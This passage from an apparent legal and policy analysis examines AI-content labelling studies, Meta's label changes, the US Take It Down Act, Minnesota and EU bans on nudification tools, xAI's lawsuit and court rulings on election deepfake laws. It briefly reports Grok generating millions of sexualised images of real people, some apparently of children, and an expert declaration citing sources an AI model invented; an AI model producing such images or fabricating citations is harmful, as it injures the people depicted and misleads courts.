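They did so even when the labels were wrong. In the group with mislabelled posts, participants largely judged AI images as the labels suggested, so they were more likely to believe an unlabelled fake. Even in the group where every label was correct, about 49 percent thought the researchers had wrongly labelled some human-made images. Still, more than three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

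The study is stronger than the earlier two on this point because it includes true claims with AI pictures. But the researchers could not find enough real posts of that kind, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. They also told participants to identify false claims, which probably made people look for clues such as labels more than they would while scrolling.

Labels that make readers doubt true claims hurt publishers who disclose honestly. A local newspaper that labels the AI image in an accurate report loses some of its readers' trust, while a competitor that hides its use of AI does not. A rule that requires labels on AI content regardless of appearance, like China's, exposes more harmless publishers to this loss of trust than Article 50, which exempts pictures that nobody would take for real.

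### News articles and political arguments

An image can serve as evidence that something happened, and learning that AI made it removes that evidence. But a reader can weigh an argument's reasons without knowing who wrote it. Labels may therefore work differently on text than on pictures, although the EU and China require them on both.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies: research on geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, and holding social media platforms liable. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages. Each participant rated one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated the policy again. The researchers told some participants that an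 expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. In the AI group, 94.6 percent believed that AI was the author, but the group's support rose by almost the same amount as in the group with no named author. The difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of roughly two points either way. The labels also did not measurably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Only older participants seemed to react against the AI label, and only in comparison with the human label.

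This is good evidence that a label would not have weakened these messages much. It is weaker evidence about propaganda in general, because few people had firm opinions on the chosen subjects and the messages relied on facts and expert endorsement. The phrase "expert AI model" is also more flattering than the plain "AI" a platform would print.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer notice and a better sample of 3,861 British adults, recruited by a survey company from randomly selected addresses. Participants read an article on universal basic income in the style of the BBC's website, and half were told in a final sentence that ChatGPT had generated the report. This notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of the scale's range. It also lowered interest in the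 policy, but not support for it.

Only one of the two studies found that a label makes a text seem less accurate, and in neither did the label change opinions about the policy. A label under Article 50 on an unreviewed article would therefore tell readers something about its origin but do little to protect them from a persuasive but one-sided case. Wang and colleagues also gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the label had less effect on how accurate these participants judged it to be. If knowing more about AI weakens the reaction, labels may already have a smaller effect than they did in mid-2024.

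### Harmless pictures and real feeds

All these results come from surveys in which people looked at posts for a few minutes and reported what they believed or would do. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person only one post, and some participants still said they had missed the label at first. People who scroll past hundreds of posts a day may miss more labels, or stop paying attention to a notice that appears everywhere. None of these experiments followed people for weeks to test this.

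The pictures are also old by the standards of AI. The American experiments used pictures that circulated in 2023, and the German one used pictures from 2024 and early 2025. Fact-checkers could identify a fake photograph of the boxer Mike Tyson from its wrong tattoos and blurred sponsor logos. Images without such mistakes give viewers less reason for doubt, so a label might now make a larger difference, and a missing label might do more damage. The German participants had an average age of 31 and good internet skills, and only four were 65 or over.

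The biggest gap in the research concerns AI content that deceives nobody. Much of what people make with AI is for entertainment, yet researchers have mostly tested labels on fakes. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, cites research in which people rated works lower once they learned that AI had made them. It leaves open whether labels change what people choose, share or pay for. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which labels made no difference to engagement, while Rijsbosch and colleagues cite others in which labelled content attracted less engagement and warn that this could discourage disclosure. If labels do reduce engagement, a broad process-based rule gives the maker of a harmless cartoon a reason to hide the use of AI.

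### "Made with AI"

Meta ran into both problems, over-inclusion and readers' interpretation of the label, when it applied a process-based label to real photographs. The Oversight Board had asked for labels on misleading media, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, but Meta chose a broader criterion. From May 2024 it put "Made with AI" on any picture whose metadata contained a standard signal of AI use, even if AI had made only a small adjustment, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

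Photo-editing software adds the same signal. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, reports that photographers triggered the label by using a generative tool to extend a background. They protested that it marked their work as fake. The label was accurate if it meant that AI had been used on the file, but "Made with AI" suggests that AI produced the picture, and the experiments indicate that many viewers would also doubt what the picture showed.

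In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". The new wording was less accusatory toward photographers, but Meta still applied it to the same images, so the label still covered too many. In September Meta moved the label for images that were only edited with AI into the post's menu, where few viewers would see it, and kept it visible on fully generated ones.

That change made the amount of AI use part of the test. Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, objects that the amount of editing is a poor guide to deception. If someone uses AI to replace one word in a president's address with a profanity, the clip is fake even though almost all of the recording is genuine. But a fully generated landscape may mislead nobody.

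On 2 December 2026 Meta moved closer to the EU's test. Its new rules for Instagram and Facebook require creators to label photorealistic AI images and video, and realistic AI audio, that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings. Minor AI edits and clearly stylised work such as cartoons need no label (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). The requirement now depends on both production process and appearance, as the EU's definition of a deep fake does. But "reasonably" suggests an ordinary viewer, whereas the European Commission also considers children and inexperienced users.

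Creators already had to disclose AI content, but not all of them did, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram now stops recommending unlabelled realistic AI posts that it detects, and it can stop recommending accounts that repeatedly offend. Creators can ask for a review, since Instagram admits its systems make mistakes. Facebook will also replace the tag "AI creators" on some accounts with "AI-generated Page", according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

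Instagram promises that a label will not in itself reduce a post's reach. That removes one reason to hide the use of AI, but viewers may still believe or like a labelled post less. A creator who expects that reaction can leave the label off. If Instagram misses the post, it circulates as apparently genuine. If Instagram detects it, the creator can add the label and become eligible for recommendations again, so the only risk is the penalty for repeated offences.

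## Intimate deepfakes: the US Take It Down Act and bans on nudification tools

A fake nude can humiliate the person it shows even if a label tells every viewer that it is fake. US federal law therefore punishes people who publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove the images. In 2026 Minnesota and the EU went further and banned nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude.

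The federal rules are in the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal offence for fakes combines all three triggers. Prosecutors must show that the image was made with software or other technology, that it looks authentic, and that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. The Act's duty to remove images is much broader and requires little more than a statement from the person depicted.

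### The definition of a "digital forgery"

The Act has separate offences for genuine intimate images and for fakes, which it calls digital forgeries. A digital forgery is an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person that somebody created with software, AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means". It must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that person when a reasonable person views it as a whole.

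The condition about technology excludes few fakes. It covers a fake that somebody assembles by hand in an image editor as well as one from an AI generator. Publishing a genuine intimate image is a parallel offence, so a defendant gains little by proving that no AI was involved. The condition could matter in cases such as a realistic oil painting or footage of a lookalike, who resembles the mayor's impersonator. A court could decide either way on the footage, because a phone camera is arguably a technological means, but the methods that the definition names all concern software or the alteration of images.

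The appearance condition excludes far more. If a student uses AI to draw a classmate naked in the style of a comic, the drawing is not a digital forgery, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The whole school may still recognise the classmate, and the humiliation may be much the same. Realism is a fairly good guide to the danger of false news, since a clip that fools nobody does less damage. It is a weaker guide to the harm of intimate images, where much of the injury comes from the exposure itself. The test makes more sense as a way to protect drawings and satire, which US free-speech law guards closely.

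The Act also takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 federal law that covers nudity and sexual acts. A fake of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside that definition.

It is less clear whether a realistic image captioned "AI-generated" falls outside the definition, since a person who views the image as a whole might also read the caption. *S. 1837*, a bill the U.S. Senate has passed, uses nearly the same test but provides that labels and context make no difference. The Take It Down Act has no such provision, so a defendant could at least argue that an honest label made the image lawful.

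### Consent, publication and harm

The Act does not make it a crime to create a digital forgery. The offence is knowingly publishing one through an online service. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove four things:

- The person did not consent to the publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
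- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

Someone who agreed to the making of an image, or who sent it to one other person, has not thereby agreed to its publication.

The last condition combines a strict trigger based on actual harm with a weaker one based on intent to harm. Either is enough, which makes the condition easier to meet. A publisher who calls the picture a joke still meets it if the victim loses a job as a result, and a publisher who acts out of spite meets it even if the victim is unharmed.

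A gap remains for images whose publishers intend no harm and whose victims cannot show any. A collector might post fakes of an actor for fellow admirers, and the actor might never find out. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes a woman who went more than seven months without knowing that someone had posted fakes with her face and name on several pornographic sites. The fakes drew hundreds of thousands of views. Until she found out, prosecutors would have had to rely on the publisher's intent or on damage to her reputation.

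The conditions differ for people under 18. Prosecutors need not prove a lack of consent, but they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Harm can take the place of this intent only if the victim is an adult. A teenager who posts a fake of an underage classmate without any such purpose therefore does not commit this offence, however badly the classmate suffers. Older laws on child sexual abuse material still apply to the images they cover.

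Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult and up to three if it depicts a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish a forgery for purposes such as extortion or intimidation, with up to 18 months in prison, or 30 months if the victim is a minor. Only the ban on threats applies before anyone publishes an image. Exceptions cover police work, court filings, medical and educational uses, and people who publish images of themselves.

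Victims cannot sue the publisher under the Act. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that the 2022 law lets victims sue over genuine images but that its application to forgeries is unsettled. Congress created separate offences for genuine images and forgeries and left the 2022 law unchanged, which suggests that the right to sue covers only genuine images. But the new Act defines a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 law, so a court could infer that the right covers forgeries too.

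### Removal within 48 hours

The Act's second part applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry user content, as well as any site that regularly publishes intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers. Since 19 May 2026, these platforms have had to give people a way to request the removal of an intimate image of themselves.

A request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. An authorised representative can also file it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". As with India's matching rule, a slightly cropped copy is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately.

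The person making the request does not have to show harm, and the removal rules do not mention the realism test or the exception for matters of public concern. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore warns that the removal duty may cover more kinds of content than the crime does. If a court reads "intimate visual depiction" to include drawings, the classmate could have the comic removed even though publishing it was not a crime.

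Critics fear that people will abuse this system. A former partner could have a consensual picture removed by falsely denying consent, and a stranger could pose as an adult performer's representative to take down the performer's legal work. The Act sets no penalty for a false request. It also protects a platform from claims over removing an image in good faith when its publication appears unlawful, even if it later proves lawful. A platform that refuses a valid request risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, so it has good reason to remove an image when in doubt.

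Supporters stress how quickly the images spread and the harm they do to victims. Survivors of such abuse and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) backed the Act, according to NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*. Victims who first had to prove harm or identify the publisher would often lose days, and more than half of victims do not know the perpetrator, according to testimony in the Minnesota case.

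The risk of abuse is also narrower than under India's takedown rules. A valid request must concern an intimate image, so a politician cannot use this procedure against an ordinary critical post. Platforms have two days to review the image, rather than two or three hours. The danger is greater for legal pornography, nude art and news photographs that show nudity. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish their removals, so outsiders will find it hard to measure how often requests are false.

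### Letters to twelve nudification sites

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. In the week before the deadline, its chairman reminded fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Apple and Discord, of their obligations. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them.

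A day later the agency warned twelve unnamed nudification sites, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reported. In its standard letter, the FTC (2026) said it had reason to believe that each site was a covered platform and had failed to comply, for example by offering no removal process. It demanded a reply within 48 hours but said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation.

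A duty to remove images is poorly suited to a site whose business is making them. A nudification service could add a request form, answer every request on time and continue to produce fakes. If it shows each picture only to the customer who ordered it, the victim will probably never learn of the picture, and it is doubtful whether the service has "published" it at all. The letter quotes both branches of the definition of a covered platform without explaining which one applies to these sites. In the letter, the FTC also reserves its general powers against unfair business practices.

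### Grok

Pressure to regulate the tools grew in early 2026, after the social network X launched an image-editing feature powered by Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to a report quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

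After protests in many countries, xAI announced in January that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis and underwear (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*). The mention of swimwear suggests that many of the 3 million images would not have met the federal definition of an intimate image.

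### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's legislators also heard about a local case in February 2026, when three women testified that a man they had known and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them. One said that he had done the same to more than 80 other women, and that she did not know where the pictures were. To charge him under the federal Act, prosecutors would first have to find that he had published them.

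The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the identifiable person. The law also forbids advertising such services. Legislators approved it by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August.

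The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. It does not have to prove that anyone published the image or suffered harm, or that the person shown refused consent. Harm matters only when the person shown sues, because a court can then award up to three times the actual damages.

The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as substantial technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human who controls the output. This is an unusual process-based trigger, because coverage depends on how little the user has to do. The ban covers a convincing fake made with a one-click app, but not an identical picture that someone spends hours making in a conventional image editor.

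The Attorney General's memorandum defends the exemption partly by arguing that edited pictures are easier to recognise as fake. This is a weak reason because the realism test already excludes pictures that look fake. A better reason is that editing by hand takes more effort. One witness said that a 12-year-old could make a pornographic fake of a classmate while walking between classes, and few 12-year-olds could do that by hand. The exemption therefore leaves skilled forgers to other laws, while the rule still stops everyone else from getting the same result without effort.

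### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026. It accepted that the state may ban the distribution of AI-made nudes of people who have not consented, but it argued that the law covers far more, and the state answered each of its main objections.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools takes the term "intimate part" from the state's criminal law on sexual assault, which lists the inner thigh and the breast among such parts. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's complaint that the ban could cover shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. The state replied that the law protects people's choice of how to present themselves. An app that puts a fully dressed man into swimming trunks takes that choice away from him, unlike a photo of a swimmer who chose to pose in trunks. This explains why the law might cover a picture without nudity,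 but it also confirms that the law reaches well beyond fake nudes.

xAI also objected that the law covers images to which the person in them has agreed, or which they made themselves. The state answered that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph. That reply shows that people have another way to get such a picture, not that an app does any harm by making one with consent. The state has a stronger argument in its evidence that the vast majority of AI-made nudes are not consensual. If consent were a defence, every operator would claim to have it, and testimony to the legislature cited a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps even asked.

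xAI's example of satire was a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. In response, the memorandum argues that the realism test exempts all parody, since nobody takes parody for fact. But it also says that the strongman picture is acceptable as long as its maker does not use an automatic tool, which implies that a realistic version from Grok would break the law.

xAI also complained that the law doesn't protect companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. It calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could face penalties of $50 billion. It said it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The state cited these numbers as proof that punishing users had not stopped the problem, and compared laws on distribution to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing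 the leak.

Texas, by contrast, made the owners of websites and apps liable if they know that the person in a nudified image did not consent, or if they fail to remove the image promptly when told. That rule spares a company deceived by a user, but it gives operators a reason not to ask about consent. Minnesota's rule gives them a reason to disable nudification altogether. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI disabled nudification for users in the state and blocked or filtered over 10 percent more of their image-editing prompts. Some of those prompts may have been harmless, but there is no breakdown.

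The courts have so far ruled on whether the state may enforce the law during the lawsuit, not on whether it is constitutional. On 31 July, district judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect. Frank (2026), in *Order*, found that xAI's delay of nearly three months after the signing suggested the harm was not immediate.

On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law until the case ended. He again found no irreparable harm to xAI and held that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional issues complex and left them open, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Five days later he declined to pause the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

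The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted that pause on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported. It is therefore unclear whether the judges doubted the law itself or only disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI.

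### The EU's ban

The EU placed its ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the AI Act's new ban, which prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers sound recordings, which neither the Take It Down Act nor Minnesota's law covers. A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent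 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, more than twice the maximum for breaking the AI Act's marking and labelling duties.

A general image generator can produce an illegal picture even if its maker never wanted it to. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU ban covers both systems designed to make such images and systems that could foreseeably produce them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, adds that providers may market their systems only with adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The EU thus recognises the two defences that xAI found lacking in Minnesota's law, consent and serious efforts at prevention. But EU regulators have to judge which safeguards are adequate, whereas Minnesota's only have to show that a user got the image.

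The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Must look real | How the image is made | Consent | Harm | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, crime of publishing a fake of an adult | yes | any software or technology | lawful with consent to publish | intended or actual | on publication or threat |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | not stated | any method, including real photographs | requester states there was none | not required | after a request |
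| Minnesota's ban (on hold) | yes | tools that need little skill | no defence | not required for state penalties | when a tool lets users make the image |
| EU ban | yes | AI only | lawful with explicit consent | not required | when a system goes on the market or into use |

Neither ban on tools covers the comic-style drawing of the classmate, because both require realism. The EU ban also does not cover realistic fakes that people make without AI. Because the AI Act does not regulate purely personal use, a private person who makes a fake at home is subject to national criminal law instead. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, describes the EU ban only as "purported to address real harms" and says lawmakers rushed it through the wrong procedure. It also notes that companies in the EU may still export systems they cannot sell there.

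NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but an anonymous site operator abroad has much less to lose than xAI. xAI has assets, lawyers and a product it wants to keep selling, and it changed Grok in Minnesota before the state had fined it. Nudification apps have advertised on mainstream social networks, so Minnesota's ban on advertising them could put pressure on anonymous operators through the companies that promote them. However, the state cannot enforce that ban while the appeal court's order stands.

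## Election deepfakes in US courts

A legislature can usually let a rule cover somewhat more than it should to keep the rule clear. US courts are much less tolerant of this when the rule restricts speech, which the First Amendment to the Constitution protects, and they may strike down a whole law because it covers too much. The Supreme Court did so in 2002, in a case about images that only appeared to show real children.

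*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* concerned a 1996 federal law that extended the ban on child sexual abuse material to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. In 1982, the Court had let states ban such material even when it was not legally obscene, because making it involves the abuse of a child. The majority in *Ashcroft* said the 1982 ruling was based on how the images were made, not on what they showed, so its reasoning did not apply to images made without a real child.

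The government argued that the images might encourage abusers and make it harder for prosecutors to prove that a picture showed a real child. The majority considered the link to later crimes too indirect. It also held that the state may not ban lawful speech just to make unlawful speech easier to suppress. Congress had in effect used appearance as a proxy for harm, and the Court rejected that proxy where there was no harm. The Court did not rule on altered photographs of identifiable children, but it noted that these affect real children's interests.

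An election deepfake usually shows a real person, as do the images covered by the Take It Down Act, so a state can identify someone the fake may injure. The state still has to explain what harm a fake speech does and how certain that harm must be before the law applies.

### California's test of likely harm

California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, restricted "materially deceptive" audio and visual media about elections. The term meant content intentionally created or modified with digital tools so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Like the EU's definition of a deep fake, this depends on both how the content was made and how it appears, but it covers the use of any digital tool, not only AI.

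The law also required that harm be likely, though nobody had to prove that it had occurred. It banned content that showed politicians doing or saying things they had not if the content was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves, and satirists could publish parodies, if they added a disclaimer in the prescribed format.

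Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged the law with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist. In July 2024 Kohls had posted a video in which an AI-made likeness of Vice President Kamala Harris said things she never said. He labelled it "PARODY" and disclosed the digital editing.

On 29 August 2025, federal district judge John Mendez ruled for the satirists in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025). He accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But because the law singled out speech by its subject and viewpoint, it also had to use the least restrictive means of serving that interest, and he held that it did not.

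Much of the ruling concerns AB 2839's test of likely harm. Defamation and fraud, the traditional exceptions to free speech that California relied on, typically require actual injury, whereas AB 2839 applied to harm that might never happen. Mendez also found the test too vague, because the same clip can help a candidate with some voters and hurt them with others. He gave the example of a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, which may please the candidate's base and alienate everyone else.

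California's lawyers had trouble applying the test. Governor Gavin Newsom had singled out the Harris video as illegal under the new law, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Early in the lawsuit, the state argued that a voter could have thought the video was real. At the later hearing, its counsel would not say whether the law covered it.

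Courts apply tests of likelihood elsewhere, for example when they ask whether a brand name is likely to confuse shoppers. That confusion doesn't depend on shoppers' politics, and a survey can measure how many shoppers are confused. But when a fake wins some votes and loses others, its net effect is not obvious before the election, and perhaps not afterward either.

The test was also one-sided, since a fake that made a candidate look heroic was lawful no matter how many voters it fooled. Mendez treated this as viewpoint discrimination. Legislators could fix this by covering flattering fakes too, but the law would then restrict even more speech.

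### Suits by any recipient, and a label on jokes

AB 2839 allowed anyone who received deceptive content to sue, whether or not it had harmed them. They could seek damages and lawyers' fees even from someone who had only republished it. Only the injured person can sue for defamation, so Mendez considered this broad right to sue the law's most significant departure from the traditional exceptions. He feared malicious lawsuits that would deter people from lawful speech.

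California had a reason to let every recipient sue, since a false message can mislead many voters without causing any of them a loss worth suing over. But this also lets a candidate's supporters sue over any unflattering joke, and a satirist has to pay for a defence even when the joke is lawful.

The state argued that parody fell outside the law because it is not presented as authentic. Mendez answered that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real, so the videos' makers would feel compelled to add the prescribed statement that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". At the required text size, the statement would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The EU's lighter rule for evidently satirical works is meant to avoid this problem.

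California asked the judge to strike down only the disclaimer rule's text-size requirement. He refused, partly because the rule on its own would have applied to jokes but not to serious attempts at deception.

### A narrower law

Mendez suggested several ways California could restrict less speech. It could allow lawsuits only by candidates who had actually been harmed, or punish only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters. It could also limit the law to demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting.

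A limit of that kind fits the mayor's video about polling stations better than AB 2839 did. The false closing time keeps residents from voting, but it doesn't necessarily damage a candidate or make anyone doubt the count. The limit would also apply to the impersonator, because a false statement about voting hours is false no matter who makes it or how it was recorded.

Minnesota has a different law against election deepfakes, which carries a criminal penalty. The table compares the three approaches, assuming the clip appears shortly before an election and its maker wants to influence the result.

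| Clip | California's AB 2839 | Minnesota's law | Rule on false voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI video of the mayor giving a false closing time | unclear | yes | yes |
| Impersonator giving the same false time | unclear | no | yes |
| Candidate's genuine speech recut to reverse its meaning | yes | probably | no |
| Realistic AI parody of a candidate, labelled by its maker | yes, unless the label has the prescribed format | no | no |
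| The same parody, reposted without its label | yes | arguably | no |
| AI video that flatters a candidate who did not agree to it | no | yes | no |

The narrowest rule would not cover a fabricated confession of bribery. The candidate would have to rely on defamation law, and defamation suits usually take far longer than a campaign.

### What remains of California's laws

The order against AB 2839 bars California's Attorney General and Secretary of State from enforcing the law, but only against the people who sued. Other satirists would need a court to follow the same reasoning.

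California appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138). The appeal was still pending in March 2026, when Liberty Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the satirists and asking the court to uphold the ruling.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. X Corp., which runs X, and The Babylon Bee were among those who sued over the two laws, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez also blocked AB 2655 in August 2025, but on a separate ground, that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and a state cannot override it. The ruling would apply to a state's duty on platforms however well the state defined a deepfake.

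### Minnesota's law and the missing label

Minnesota's 2023 law defines a deep fake as a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, rather than on someone's ability to impersonate the person. This exempts comedians who do impressions, but also mimics who set out to deceive.

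*No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the other conditions of Minnesota's law. A person commits the offence by spreading a deep fake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person must also know, or have reason to know, that it is a deep fake. Since 2024 the law has also applied before party nominating conventions and once absentee voting has started.

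Minnesota's law does not require that a fake be likely to do harm, so a prosecutor need not predict how voters will react. It also covers flattering fakes, which avoids one of the defects Mendez found in California's law. But the intent condition excludes few political clips, because satirists often want to influence elections too. The law's limits therefore come mostly from the realism test and the condition that the person depicted did not consent.

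Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Elon Musk had shared the Harris video on X without saying that it was a parody, and Franson reshared his post without saying so either. On 9 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit found that the law did not threaten Kohls, because he had labelled the video as parody and viewers could not reasonably take it as fact. The court found that Franson's unlabelled repost was "arguably proscribed".

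The law thus did not cover the video when Kohls posted it, but arguably did cover the same video two posts later. In practice, makers can avoid Minnesota's ban under the court's reading by adding a label, and that reading sets no required size. This burdens satirists far less than California's notice, but it also lets a deceiver easily get around the rule by marking a fake as parody and waiting for others to repost it without the mark. A court might well disregard a tiny or insincere label, but the judges did not have to consider one.

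Franson, who had voted for the law, still lost her request for a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months after it passed to ask for one. The judges did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. When the plaintiffs' counsel asked for guidance on that question, the court replied that it "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters unnecessary to its decision. Minnesota could therefore keep enforcing the law during the lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). In March the plaintiffs asked all the judges of the Eighth Circuit to reconsider the case (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

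A later ruling from the same court gives a weak hint about the merits. Stras (2026), writing for a different panel in August, disagreed with a district court that had thought Minnesota could punish people for saying they believe certain felons cannot vote. Those speakers were disputing what the law allows, whereas a deepfake shows an invented event. Still, the ruling suggests that the court will scrutinize criminal penalties for election speech.

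### When a correction comes too late

The states' best argument is that the alternatives to their laws can come too late. Mendez pointed to defamation, privacy and copyright claims as less restrictive remedies, but winning such a case a year later does not change the election result. Correcting a lie works only if the correction reaches voters before they vote.

California's legislature cited the January 2024 robocalls in which a voice like President Biden's urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Suppose such a call reaches 100,000 supporters of one candidate the night before an election, and a correction reaches 60,000 of them by morning. If one in ten of the remaining 40,000 stays home, the candidate loses 4,000 votes, and no court can identify those voters afterwards or let them vote again.

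California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter them. The satirists' expert replied that X's crowd-sourced Community Notes and its chatbot Grok already work at scale. Judge Mendez accepted this as evidence that less restrictive methods exist, and held that California had not shown those methods would fail. The reply does not fully answer the state's concern, because a tool can handle millions of posts and still reach voters too late. The state lost on this point largely because it bore the burden of proof.

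The district court also excluded an expert declaration on deepfakes that Minnesota had submitted, because it cited sources that an AI model had invented.

The argument that there is too little time to answer a fake before people vote also supports only a short restriction. Candidates and journalists have weeks to answer a fake published 80 days before an election, yet Minnesota's law treats it the same as one published the night before. Early voting justifies a somewhat longer period, since a correction in the last week comes too late for people who have already voted.

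Criminal punishment after an election does not restore votes lost to a deepfake, so it helps only if it deters people beforehand. In Minnesota, a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office, so a campaign that wins with a fake could lose what it gained. The penalty has less force against anonymous supporters, who have no nomination or office to lose. It also gives prosecutors and courts a drastic power, since they could reverse an election over a disputed video.

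### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

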